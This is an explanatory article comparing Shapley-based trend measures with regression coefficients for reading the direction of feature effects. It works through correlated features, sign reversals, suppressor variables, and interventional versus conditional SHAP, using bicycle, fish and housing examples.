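# Feature-importance explanations under added noise: Shapley-based trend measures and regression coefficients compared

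## Feature importance, direction of effect and Shapley values

Feature importance methods measure how much a predictive model depends on each of its inputs, called features. The quantity the model predicts is called the target. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use a typical dataset that covers 731 days at a bicycle-hire scheme. The target is the number of rentals, and the 12 features include temperature, humidity and season. An analyst would want to know which features matter, whether rentals rise or fall with each one, and whether the answers would hold if the data were noisier, for example because of a less accurate thermometer.

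Gerstorfer, Hahn-Klimroth and Krieg (2023), in *A Notion of Feature Importance by Decorrelation and Detection of Trends*, compared several measures of the direction of a feature's effect, including linear regression coefficients and a measure based on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit. They added increasing amounts of random noise to their data and reported that, for informative features, the Shapley-based measure was the most robust and the regression coefficient less so.

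### Importance and trend, model and data

A feature's importance is an unsigned measure of how much it matters to a model's predictions. Its trend is a signed number that gives the direction in which the prediction or the target moves as the feature increases. A feature can be very important and have little or no trend. For example, if rentals peak at 22 degrees and fall on both sides, temperature matters, but rentals neither rise nor fall consistently as it increases.

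Charts of feature importance do not always show both the size and the direction of a feature's effect. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a model of mortality on 14,407 people and 79 features. Their bar chart showed one average magnitude per feature. A second plot, with a dot for every person, also showed that men had a higher predicted risk than women, and that some medical tests with small average magnitudes sharply raised the predicted risk of a few people.

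It also matters whether a statement of importance or trend is about the data or a model. We can say that warm days had more rentals from the data alone. If we say that a fitted model predicts more rentals when its temperature input goes up, we are describing the model, and the statement can be true even if the model is bad. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make this distinction precise by defining when a feature is irrelevant. One definition for the data is that the feature and the target are statistically independent. A feature is irrelevant to the model if the prediction function returns the same output whatever value the feature takes. They also define irrelevance for predictive accuracy and for causal effect, and show by counterexample that the various conditions are not equivalent.

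A medical example in *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how a feature's effect on a model's prediction can differ from its effect in the world. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes, but a good model that uses both glucose and carbohydrate will lower its estimate of diabetes as carbohydrate rises. For example, after a breakfast of 20 units, the expected glucose is 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for a diabetic one, so a reading of 130 suggests diabetes. After 110 units, the expected figures are 129 and 169, so the same reading suggests the patient is healthy. More carbohydrate does lower the model's predicted risk, but this doesn't mean that eating a larger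 breakfast makes a patient less likely to have diabetes.

Whether an analyst needs a claim about the model or about the data depends on the task. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example of each in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know about the bank's particular model, while a biologist looking for the genes that determine how a leukaemia responds to a drug has little interest in the particular model. Using a model can still help with claims about data, because it can reveal a trend that noise hides in the raw figures. But as Gerstorfer and colleagues concede, the trend is only as reliable as the model.

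### Correlation, regression and the random forest

The simplest measures of trend need only the data. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

r(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y) / (σ(X) σ(Y)),

where the covariance Cov(X, Y) is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means, and σ is the standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only when the points lie exactly on a sloping straight line. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks,

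ρ(X, Y) = r(R(X), R(Y)),

where R replaces each value by its place in the sorted list. It therefore reaches 1 for any relation that always rises, straight or not. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and their cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, Pearson's r is about 0.95 and Spearman's ρ is exactly 1.

Both coefficients describe marginal association: how a feature and the target move together when one ignores the other features. Least-squares regression brings the other features in. It fits a linear model

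ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

by choosing the coefficients β that make the sum of the squared errors (y − ŷ)² as small as possible. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the prediction when x₁ rises by one unit and every other feature stays where it is, so it describes partial association. Ewald and colleagues give a case in which the two kinds of association differ. Let the target be identical to a first feature, and let a second feature be a slightly noisy copy of the first. The second feature has a correlation above 0.95 with the target, but its regression coefficient is zero, since it adds nothing once the first is known. With correlated features a coefficient can even have the opposite sign to the correlation. Its size, moreover, depends on units (a coefficient per degree Fahrenheit is five ninths of one per degree Celsius), though its sign does not.

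A random forest has no coefficients to read. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, built it out of decision trees. A tree splits the rows of the data in two by a threshold on one feature, for instance temperature below or above 12 degrees, then splits each part again, and so on down to small groups called leaves. Its prediction for a new case is the average target among the training rows in the leaf where the case lands. At each step the algorithm picks the split that most reduces the variance of the target within the resulting groups. A forest of M trees predicts the average of its trees,

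m(x) = (1/M) [m₁(x) + m₂(x) + … + m_M(x)].

Averaging identical trees would be pointless, so the method randomises them in two ways. Each tree is grown on a random sample of the rows, and each split considers only a random subset of the features. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) gives the standard R package's defaults for predicting a number as 500 trees, a third of the features at each split, and no further splitting in groups of fewer than five rows. Because the features are chosen at random, a near-duplicate of a good feature will be used for some splits where the good feature was left out.

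Breiman listed being "relatively robust to outliers and noise" among the advantages of random forests, referring to the accuracy of their predictions. Gerstorfer and colleagues' claim is about the trend computed from a forest, which may not be robust even if the predictions are.

### The Shapley value

Without coefficients, one needs some other way to say what each feature contributed to a prediction. The usual one comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who turn up for work. To find what employee i deserves, let the staff arrive one at a time, note how much the profit rises when i walks in, and average that rise over every possible order of arrival. As a formula, for n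 players,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out and |S| is the number of members of S. The bracket with factorials is just the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single colleague and 1/3 for both colleagues together.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave the application of Shapley values to machine learning its present form and the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. In SHAP, the players are the features of one case, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the values of the features in S are known. A feature's SHAP value is its Shapley value in this game.

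Suppose a model predicts 100 rentals on any cold day, 200 on a warm wet day and 400 on a warm dry day, and the four kinds of day (cold and wet, cold and dry, warm and wet, warm and dry) are equally common. The average prediction is 200, so the prediction for a warm dry day is 200 above average. We can divide this difference between warmth and dryness by adding them in each order and averaging their contributions. If warmth is added first, the expected prediction rises from 200 to 300, the average over warm days, and dryness adds the remaining 100. If dryness is added first, the expected prediction rises from 200 to 250, the average over dry days, and warmth adds the remaining 150. The average contribution is therefore (100 + 150)/2 = 125 for warmth and (100 + 50)/2 = 75 for dryness.

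The same arithmetic for the other days gives the full set:

| Day | Prediction | SHAP value of warmth | SHAP value of dryness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, dry | 400 | +125 | +75 |
| Warm, wet | 200 | +75 | −75 |
| Cold, dry | 100 | −125 | +25 |
| Cold, wet | 100 | −75 | −25 |

In every row the two SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average of 200. This is the efficiency property, which holds for any model and any number of features:

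φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that give each feature one additive share, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares and a baseline value must add up to the model's output for the input being explained, which they call local accuracy. A missing feature must get a share of zero. A feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more.

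Each SHAP value applies to a single prediction. Practitioners average the absolute values to get one figure per feature for a whole dataset. This average is called SHAP importance, and Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) write it as E|φᵢ| in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. In the table, it is 100 for warmth and 50 for dryness. The absolute value is needed because each column sums to zero, but it also removes the sign. If the analyst had recorded wetness instead of dryness, the importance would still be 50 but the trend would reverse. Gerstorfer and colleagues recover a sign by correlating a feature's SHAP values with the feature's values.

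The calculation never uses actual rental figures. SHAP importance primarily describes the model, and it can be computed just as exactly for a model that predicts badly.

### What stands in for an absent feature

A model such as a random forest cannot make a prediction knowing only that a day is warm; it also needs a value for dryness. The example averaged over dry and wet days equally, which was harmless because warmth and dryness were independent. Suppose instead that four fifths of warm days are dry but only one fifth of cold days are, so that half of all days are still dry. There are now two reasonable ways to supply the missing dryness value.

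Interventional SHAP values draw the absent features from their overall distribution, whatever the known features are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

Here x_S stands for the known values and X_rest for the randomly drawn remainder. Half of all days are dry, so the expected prediction given warmth is still 300. Conditional SHAP values draw the absent features only from cases that match the known ones:

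v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

Four fifths of the matching days are dry, so the expected prediction is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 200 = 360. The interventional version is also called "marginal" and the conditional version "observational". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that the two agree when the features are mutually independent, and consider the choice between them often the most consequential one in a Shapley analysis. The uniqueness proof does not settle this choice, because it picks out one way of sharing the credit only after v has been defined.

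The word "interventional" refers to changing an algorithm's inputs, not the real features those inputs record. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) stress this distinction in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Setting the temperature input to 25 does not warm the city, and the calculation uses no knowledge of causal relationships in the weather.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version and used the interventional version as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues replied that the interventional version is the right definition, not an approximation. The interventional version is more common in practice, largely because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, who may be the only person of exactly that height in a dataset.

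Drawing features independently also has a drawback, since it feeds the model combinations that never occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this to construct a function of two features, with all the data lying on a ring, for which the first feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every data point even though the function varies with that feature. A SHAP importance of zero therefore does not prove that a model ignores a feature. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. A small average then justifies dropping the feature.

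## Why a regression coefficient can change sign when features are correlated

Correlated features complicate the interpretation of regression coefficients as well as SHAP values. A feature's coefficient describes its partial association with the target, and correlation with other features can make this differ in sign from its marginal association. This can happen with only two features.

### The two-feature formula

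Suppose we standardise two features and a target, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average product of any two of these variables is then their correlation. Write r₁y and r₂y for the features' correlations with the target, and r₁₂ for their correlation with each other. Least squares chooses β₁ and β₂ to minimise the average of (y − β₁x₁ − β₂x₂)². At the minimum the errors have no correlation with either feature, since otherwise a small change in that feature's coefficient would reduce them further. This gives two equations:

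r₁y = β₁ + r₁₂β₂

r₂y = r₁₂β₁ + β₂

Multiplying the second by r₁₂ and subtracting it from the first removes β₂ and leaves

β₁ = (r₁y − r₁₂r₂y) / (1 − r₁₂²).

The formula for β₂ is the same with the two features swapped.

Suppose two features correlate with the target at r₁y = 0.6 and r₂y = 0.9, and with each other at r₁₂ = 0.8. The standardized coefficients are then β₁ = (0.6 − 0.72)/0.36 = −0.33 and β₂ = (0.9 − 0.48)/0.36 = 1.17. The first feature has a negative coefficient even though it correlates positively with the target. Its correlation is the sum of its own coefficient and an indirect contribution through the second feature, 0.6 = −0.33 + 0.8 × 1.17. The indirect contribution arises because cases with a high first feature usually have a high second feature too, and at 0.93 it outweighs the −0.33.

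If the features' correlations with the target stay at 0.6 and 0.9, the coefficients depend on r₁₂ as follows:

| r₁₂ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | −0.33 | 1.17 |
| 0.85 | −0.59 | 1.41 |

The denominator is always positive, so the numerator alone determines the sign. *Reading Multiple Regression from an Ellipsoid Inscribed in the Unit Hypercube* (Shimono, 2026) states that the coefficient and the correlation have opposite signs exactly when r₁y lies strictly between zero and r₁₂r₂y. For positive correlations, *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) writes the same condition as r₁₂ > r₁y/r₂y. In the example, this ratio is 0.67, so β₁ passes through zero at r₁₂ = 0.67. Because r₁₂ cannot exceed 1, only the coefficient of the feature with the weaker correlation to the target can change sign.

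A coefficient can be negative even when the two features and the target are all positively correlated. If the features have correlations of 0.40 and 0.20 with the target and 0.60 with each other, the first coefficient is 0.44 and the second is −0.06. This surprises even people who teach regression. Allison (2022), in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, admits to having first told a questioner that a coefficient could not exceed its feature's correlation with the target when all three correlations were positive.

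For models with more than two features, *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects* (2015) gives a condition under which adding a group of features cannot change the sign of a coefficient. It uses the group's multiple correlations with the feature of interest and with the target, both computed after removing what the model's other features explain. The sign cannot change if the product of these two correlations is smaller than the absolute value of the partial correlation between the feature and the target before the group was added. When the model starts with only the feature of interest and one feature is added, this reduces to the two-feature condition.

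### Opposite associations that are both real

An analyst might see a flipped sign for two different reasons. The first is that the partial association really does have the opposite sign from the marginal one, so the flipped sign is correct.

*Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (Hu and Yang, 2026) gives a similar example using body measurements. Body fat has a correlation of 0.62 with weight and 0.82 with abdomen size, and weight and abdomen size have a correlation of 0.87. From these correlations, the formula gives a coefficient of −0.38 for weight and 1.15 for abdomen size. Heavier people do have more body fat on average. But if two people have the same abdomen size, the heavier one is probably taller or more muscular, so we would expect that person to have a lower percentage of fat.

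The same reversal happens with categories, where it is called Simpson's paradox. Nickerson and Brown describe a comparison of two kidney stone treatments in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet open surgery did better for both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Its overall rate was lower because surgeons had used it on 263 of the 343 large stones, which were harder to treat, and only 87 of the 357 small ones.

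Economists often say a coefficient has the "wrong sign" when it contradicts what they expected. *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) collects 40 examples, and in some of them the expectation was wrong. A regression of house prices on floor area, bathrooms, bedrooms and the presence of a family room gave the family room a negative coefficient. With floor area fixed, a family room takes space from other rooms, such as the bedrooms or a dining room. In another regression, on the auction prices of young racehorses, the mother's prize money had a positive coefficient but her number of wins had a negative one, because among mares with equal prize money, those with more wins had won races with smaller prizes.

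Both signs can describe the data correctly, but only one may answer the analyst's question. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, simulated 1,000 men whose adult blood pressure had a correlation of 0.11 with birth weight and 0.50 with current weight. The two weights had a correlation of 0.52. These correlations give birth weight a coefficient of −0.21 when current weight is in the model, so low birth weight looks harmful, although it looks mildly protective when current weight is left out. If birth weight affects blood pressure partly through adult weight, holding adult weight fixed removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. The correlations cannot determine which analysis to use, and Gilthorpe and Tu (2020), in a *Response to* Nickerson and Brown, argue that the choice needs causal thinking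 about the context.

### Signs that vary from sample to sample

The second reason for a flipped sign is sampling error. Small errors in the estimated correlations matter more when the formula divides by a small number, and 1 − r₁₂² is small when the features are nearly duplicates. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, derive the variance of a coefficient over repeated samples with the same feature values. For two standardised features it is

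Var(β₁) = (σ²/n) × 1/(1 − r₁₂²),

where n is the number of cases and σ² is the variance of the target that remains once the features are known. The last factor is the variance inflation factor. It is 2.8 at r₁₂ = 0.8 and about 25 at r₁₂ = 0.98. With more features, the r₁₂² in it becomes the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain.

Suppose the true coefficient is 0.1, with 100 cases and σ = 0.5. If the features are uncorrelated, the standard error is 0.05 and about 2% of samples will give a negative estimate. At r₁₂ = 0.8, the standard error rises to 0.083 and about 12% of estimates are negative. At 0.98, it is 0.25 and about 35% are negative. The errors of the two coefficients also tend to have opposite signs, because the data determine the combined effect of two nearly identical features much more precisely than their separate effects. One of Kennedy's examples is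 a demand curve for coffee estimated from the prices of coffee and tea, which rise and fall together over time. An estimate that people buy more coffee when its price goes up may be due only to sampling error.

More data fixes this second problem but not the first. Sharma and colleagues showed this with 21,263 superconducting materials, using 81 features of each material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it loses its electrical resistance. When they fitted a regression to each of 500 resamples of 810 materials, many coefficients varied by at least their own average size. With 16,200 materials per resample, the variation shrank greatly, but the average coefficients hardly changed. These included the coefficients of the arithmetic and geometric means of the atomic masses in a material, which had opposite signs even though the two features are strongly correlated with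 each other and their correlations with the target have the same sign.

Sharma and colleagues regard opposite signs on the arithmetic and geometric means as physically inconsistent, since the two means carry similar information, but that may be too harsh. The arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by more when the masses are more unequal, so weights of opposite sign could capture an effect of inequality. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also had direct measures of spread, such as the standard deviation. The experiment does establish that the opposite signs were not an accident of small samples.

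A common remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty, α/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients, to half the mean squared error. Sharma and colleagues found that with α = 0.1 the coefficients varied much less and their signs tended to follow those of the simple correlations. The two-feature formula shows why, since the penalty changes the numerator of β₁ to (1 + α)r₁y − r₁₂r₂y. In the example with correlations of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, this becomes positive once α is above 0.2. The sign an analyst reports can therefore depend on a setting chosen for other reasons. Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of coefficients can change drastically with α while the quality of the predictions stays about the same.

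Another remedy is to drop one of the correlated features. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* repeats the advice not to use two features with a correlation above 0.7 in the same model. Franses and Heij, in *Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity*, reject dropping features as a cure for wrong signs, and attribute such signs to correlations with variables that the model omits. This fits the variance formula, because if the model is correct, correlation among its features makes the estimates more scattered but leaves them centred on the right value. Dropping the second feature would turn β₁ into r₁y, which is more stable but no longer measures the first feature's association with the outcome when the second is held fixed.

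An analyst cannot use a significance test or the variance inflation factor to decide which sign to believe. Kalnins (2018), in *Multicollinearity*, found 64 articles in one management journal with pairs of large coefficients of opposite sign, all apparently significant, and argues that such results may be false positives. Hu and Yang prove that a large enough pool of candidate variables will, with high probability, contain one that reverses the sign of a chosen coefficient when added to the regression and makes the new sign look significant. The variance inflation factor is calculated without the target. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) includes a regression in which two predictors had a correlation of 0.306 with each other, and of −0.022 and −0.129 with the outcome. The inflation factor is only 1.1, but the weaker predictor's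 coefficient changed sign because 0.306 is well above the ratio of the other two correlations, 0.17.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can also get a large coefficient when it has no marginal association with the target. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give a two-feature example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The target is a signal z. The first feature is the signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the disturbance alone, x₂ = η, which is independent of z. A model that uses only x₂ can do no better than chance, but the weights (1, −1) predict z perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z.

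Features like x₂ are called suppressors because they remove unwanted variation from another feature. If the signal and the disturbance both have variance 1, then r₁y = 0.71, r₂y = 0 and r₁₂ = 0.71. The formula gives standardised coefficients of 1.41 and −1, which correspond to weights of 1 and −1 in the original units. The first feature alone explains half of the target's variance, and the two together explain all of it. Carbohydrate intake is a suppressor in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, where it is used to correct the glucose reading for breakfast.

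The sign of a suppressor's weight depends on how the disturbance enters the two measurements. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) let x₁ = a₁z + d₁η and x₂ = d₂η, where z is the signal and η is the disturbance. The best weight for x₂ is then −d₁/(a₁d₂), which is negative if all three constants are positive. Reversing the sign of the disturbance in x₂ would make the weight positive. They also imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model will use the patient's sex to correct the marker, and a doctor who sees a large coefficient for sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

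Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that interpreting a model's weights requires knowing how its features are correlated. If the features were independent, weights of 1 and −1 would mean that the model combines two separate pieces of evidence about the target, but in the example they mean that it uses one feature to remove noise from the other. Replacing coefficients with another method doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, since SHAP values also give credit to suppressors.

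Martin and Haufe remark that the published definitions of "suppressor" partly contradict each other. *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005) traces the term to Horst, who in 1941 applied it to a feature that has no correlation with the target but improves the prediction. Darlington in 1968 defined a suppressor by its negative coefficient. The first feature in the worked example has a correlation of 0.6 with the target and a coefficient of −0.33, so it fits Darlington's definition but not Horst's. Nickerson and Brown call this case negative suppression, the only one of their three types in which a sign reverses.

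### The fish and housing results

Gerstorfer and colleagues found flipped coefficient signs in both of their real datasets, without any added noise. The first dataset covers seven species of fish sold at a market. They predicted a fish's length from its weight, height and width, all of which correlate positively with length, and repeated the analysis on 100 resamples, each containing 70% of the data. Height had a negative coefficient in the linear model. Every other measure of trend was positive, including the Shapley-based one and two new measures that compare the average target on either side of each split in a random forest.

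The second dataset describes housing in California districts in the 1990 census. The target is the median house value, and the features include income, location, population and the numbers of households, bedrooms and rooms. The total number of rooms correlates positively with value. Again, the linear model gave this feature a negative coefficient, while all the other measures were positive.

Gerstorfer and colleagues conclude that reading a trend from a linear coefficient "can be very misleading, even for very simple datasets". The guide to modelling in ecology similarly warns that correlated features, such as body length and body mass, can lead researchers to misread the direction of an effect. But the true direction of the effects is not known for either dataset. The only evidence that the coefficients are wrong is that they disagree with the correlations and with the measures taken from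 the forest, and a correct partial association can also disagree with a correlation.

Gerstorfer and colleagues do not consider what a negative coefficient for height would mean if it were correct. Geometry suggests an answer, though this is an inference and not a published finding. A fish's weight is roughly proportional to its length times its height times its width. If one fish is 30 cm long and 10 cm high, another of the same weight and width that is 12 cm high should be about 25 cm long. Taller fish are longer on average because big fish are big in every dimension, but among fish of the same weight and width, a taller fish has to be shorter from head to tail.

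This argument applies equally to width, so it doesn't explain why Gerstorfer and colleagues mention a negative coefficient only for height. One possible reason is that a linear model can't reproduce a product of three measurements. Among fish of the same shape, weight grows with the cube of length, and UCLA OARC's *Why don't my regression coefficients make sense?* shows that fitting a straight line to a curved relation can itself change the direction of a coefficient. Another possible reason is that the data mix species. A bream is tall for its length and a pike is long and low, so height may partly stand in for species, which was not among the model's features. Sampling error is a less likely explanation, because the negative sign was the average result over 100 resamples. However, those resamples shared most of their fish, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent samples would be.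 Fitting the model to the logarithms of the measurements, with species as a feature, would separate most of these possibilities.

The housing coefficient is also plausible as a partial association, though this is again an inference. Among districts with the same income and the same numbers of households and bedrooms, those with more rooms have more spacious homes. Land may be cheaper in these districts. The features include latitude, longitude and closeness to the ocean, but a linear model can capture land prices only crudely from these.

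The verdict is right about one common use of coefficients. It is a mistake to read the negative sign as meaning that taller fish tend to be shorter in length, or that districts with more rooms tend to have cheaper houses. But the coefficients may still be right about what happens when the other features stay fixed, and a positive correlation between a feature and the target is not evidence against that.

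## How Shapley values are turned into a measure of trend

For both fish height and the number of rooms, the Shapley-based measure was positive where the coefficient was negative. A dataset of 1,000 cases has 1,000 SHAP values for each feature. To get a single signed number from them, Gerstorfer and colleagues correlate a feature's SHAP values with the feature's own values. If X stands for the values and s(X) for the SHAP values, the Shapley-based trend is

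r_S = r(X, s(X)) or ρ_S = ρ(X, s(X)),

where r is Pearson's coefficient and ρ is Spearman's. It is positive when the cases with high values of the feature tend to have high SHAP values too.

In the bicycle example, a warm day counts as 1 and a cold day as 0. The SHAP values of warmth are 125 and 75 on the warm days and −125 and −75 on the cold ones, which gives r_S = 0.97. r_S is 0.89 for dryness and would be −0.89 for wetness.

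The paper's list of what its software calculates doesn't match this definition, because it describes a correlation between the SHAP values and the target. If a model has learned that rentals fall as humidity rises, the SHAP values of humidity are high on days with low humidity, when rentals are high. They therefore correlate positively with the target even though the trend is negative. The same would happen with almost any useful feature, so this correlation would not show the direction of the trend. The software probably followed the definition, because Gerstorfer and colleagues report a negative Shapley-based trend for population in the housing data, where population has a weak negative correlation with house value. They also write that a trend is negative if low values of the feature lower its SHAP value, but that describes a positive trend.

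### What the measure keeps of a linear model

For a linear model, interventional SHAP values have a simple formula. The expected prediction v(S) contains βⱼxⱼ for each known feature and βⱼμⱼ for each absent one, where μⱼ is the feature's mean. When feature i becomes known, its own term changes from βᵢμᵢ to βᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. The change is the same in every order, so the average over orders is

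φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

Chen and colleagues use this identity to compare the two versions of SHAP, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates it. It means that a plot of a feature's SHAP values against its own values is a perfectly straight line. The correlation r_S is therefore exactly 1 if the coefficient is positive and exactly −1 if it is negative, whether the coefficient is 0.001 or 1,000. (If the coefficient is zero, every SHAP value is zero and the correlation is undefined.)

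For a linear model, r_S has the same sign as the coefficient but doesn't reflect its size, so the sign of r_S can't be more robust than the coefficient's. If a coefficient is 0.02 in one resample and −0.02 in the next, r_S changes from 1 to −1.

If Gerstorfer and colleagues had computed interventional SHAP values for their linear model of the fish data, height would have had a trend of −1, in full agreement with its coefficient. They computed SHAP values for a random forest instead, so their comparison changes both the model and the way of reading a trend from it. A forest may well learn a different relationship from the same data. A tree chooses each split by looking at one feature at a time, so its first splits follow marginal associations, and taller fish are longer on average.

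In non-linear models, r_S can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and its absolute value shows how closely the SHAP values follow a straight line. *An Interpretable Linguistically-Grounded Analysis of Scene Saliency in Movie Screenplays* (2026) uses r_S this way for a model that predicts which scenes in a film script are important. It treats an absolute correlation above 0.85 as a strong linear relationship between a feature and its SHAP values, and lower values as signs of non-linear or context-dependent effects. For example, a scene's depth in a tree that represents the discourse structure has a correlation of 0.93.

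Interactions between features, as well as curved effects, can bring the correlation below 1. Warmth and dryness take only two values each, so neither can have a curved effect, but their correlations are 0.97 and 0.89 because dryness matters more on warm days than on cold ones.

To recover the size of an effect, one can fit a straight line to the SHAP values. The Shapley slope is the slope of that line,

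Cov(X, s(X)) / Var(X) = r_S × σ(s(X)) / σ(X).

The Shapley slope always has the same sign as r_S, but it is in units of the prediction per unit of the feature. In the bicycle example, the slope is 200 rentals for warmth, which is the difference between the average predictions for warm and cold days, and 100 rentals for dryness, which is the difference between the average predictions for dry and wet days. For a linear model with interventional SHAP values, the Shapley slope equals the coefficient βᵢ, so it gives the analyst no additional information.

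### How the version of SHAP can decide the sign

Conditional SHAP values differ from interventional ones when features are correlated. In the earlier example, two standardised features have correlations of 0.6 and 0.9 with the target and 0.8 with each other, and their coefficients are −0.33 and 1.17. The first feature's interventional SHAP value is φ₁ = −0.33x₁, and its trend is −1.

For the conditional version, assume that the expected value of either feature is 0.8 times the other, as it is for normally distributed features. If x₁ becomes known first, the expected prediction changes by −0.33x₁ directly, and by a further 1.17 × 0.8x₁ = 0.93x₁ because x₁ also tells us what to expect of x₂. The total is 0.6x₁. If x₂ is already known, we were expecting a first feature of 0.8x₂, so learning its actual value changes the prediction by −0.33(x₁ − 0.8x₂). The average of the two changes is

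φ₁ = 0.133(x₁ + x₂).

This rises with x₁, with a correlation of 0.95. The same model and data therefore give the first feature a trend of −1 or 0.95, depending on which version of SHAP the analyst uses.

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Regression coefficient | −0.33 | 1.17 |
| Interventional r_S | −1 | 1 |
| Interventional Shapley slope | −0.33 | 1.17 |
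| Conditional r_S | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Conditional Shapley slope | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The conditional version does not always agree with the correlation either. For a least-squares model with two standardised features, the conditional Shapley slope of the first is r₁y − r₁₂r₂y/2. The numerator of the regression coefficient is r₁y − r₁₂r₂y, so the conditional slope subtracts half as much. It therefore lies between marginal and partial association, and a strong enough second feature can still make it negative. For example, if the two features have correlations of 0.2 and 0.6 with the target and 0.8 with each other, the first has a conditional slope of −0.04 and a trend of −0.21, despite its positive correlation with the target.

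Both signs in the table are correct because the two values measure different things. In Sarpong and Commey's terms, the interventional value measures how the prediction would change if we forced a feature to a different value, and the conditional value measures how the expected prediction changes once we observe the feature. Raising x₁ in the model's input while leaving x₂ alone lowers the prediction, but a case with a high x₁ probably has a high x₂ too, so observing a high x₁ is a reason to expect a higher prediction.

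Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional version, but Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland for the opposite view in risk management, where that version can give implausibly large values to highly correlated features.

Critics object to the conditional version because it can give credit to a feature the model does not use. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with a linear model of two correlated features. If β₁ is zero in the example above, the first feature still gets φ₁ = 0.4β₂x₁, so it has a perfect trend of 1 when β₂ is positive, even though the model does not use it. Chen and colleagues show the same effect with survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index, which they left out of the model, had importance under the conditional version but none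 under the interventional one.

Chen and colleagues tested interventional and conditional Shapley values on their two tasks, the loan decision and the search for genes. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with their averages, in order of Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much further when the order came from interventional values. For the second task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values ranked more of those 40 genes near the top. Both experiments support choosing the version to suit the question, but they compare importance rankings and do not test whether either version gets a trend's sign right.

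Interventional values also recovered more of the true genes when the model used a different penalty, called the elastic net, which spreads weights over correlated genes. Fitting this model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Correlation can change the size of a conditional Shapley slope as well as its sign. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses a linear model with coefficients of 1, 1 and 5. As the correlation in the simulated data increases, the conditional Shapley values of the gene variable rise more steeply with the variable, because they include part of the effect of the feature whose coefficient is 5. The points also scatter slightly more around the line. Each feature's interventional Shapley values stay equal to its coefficient times the feature.

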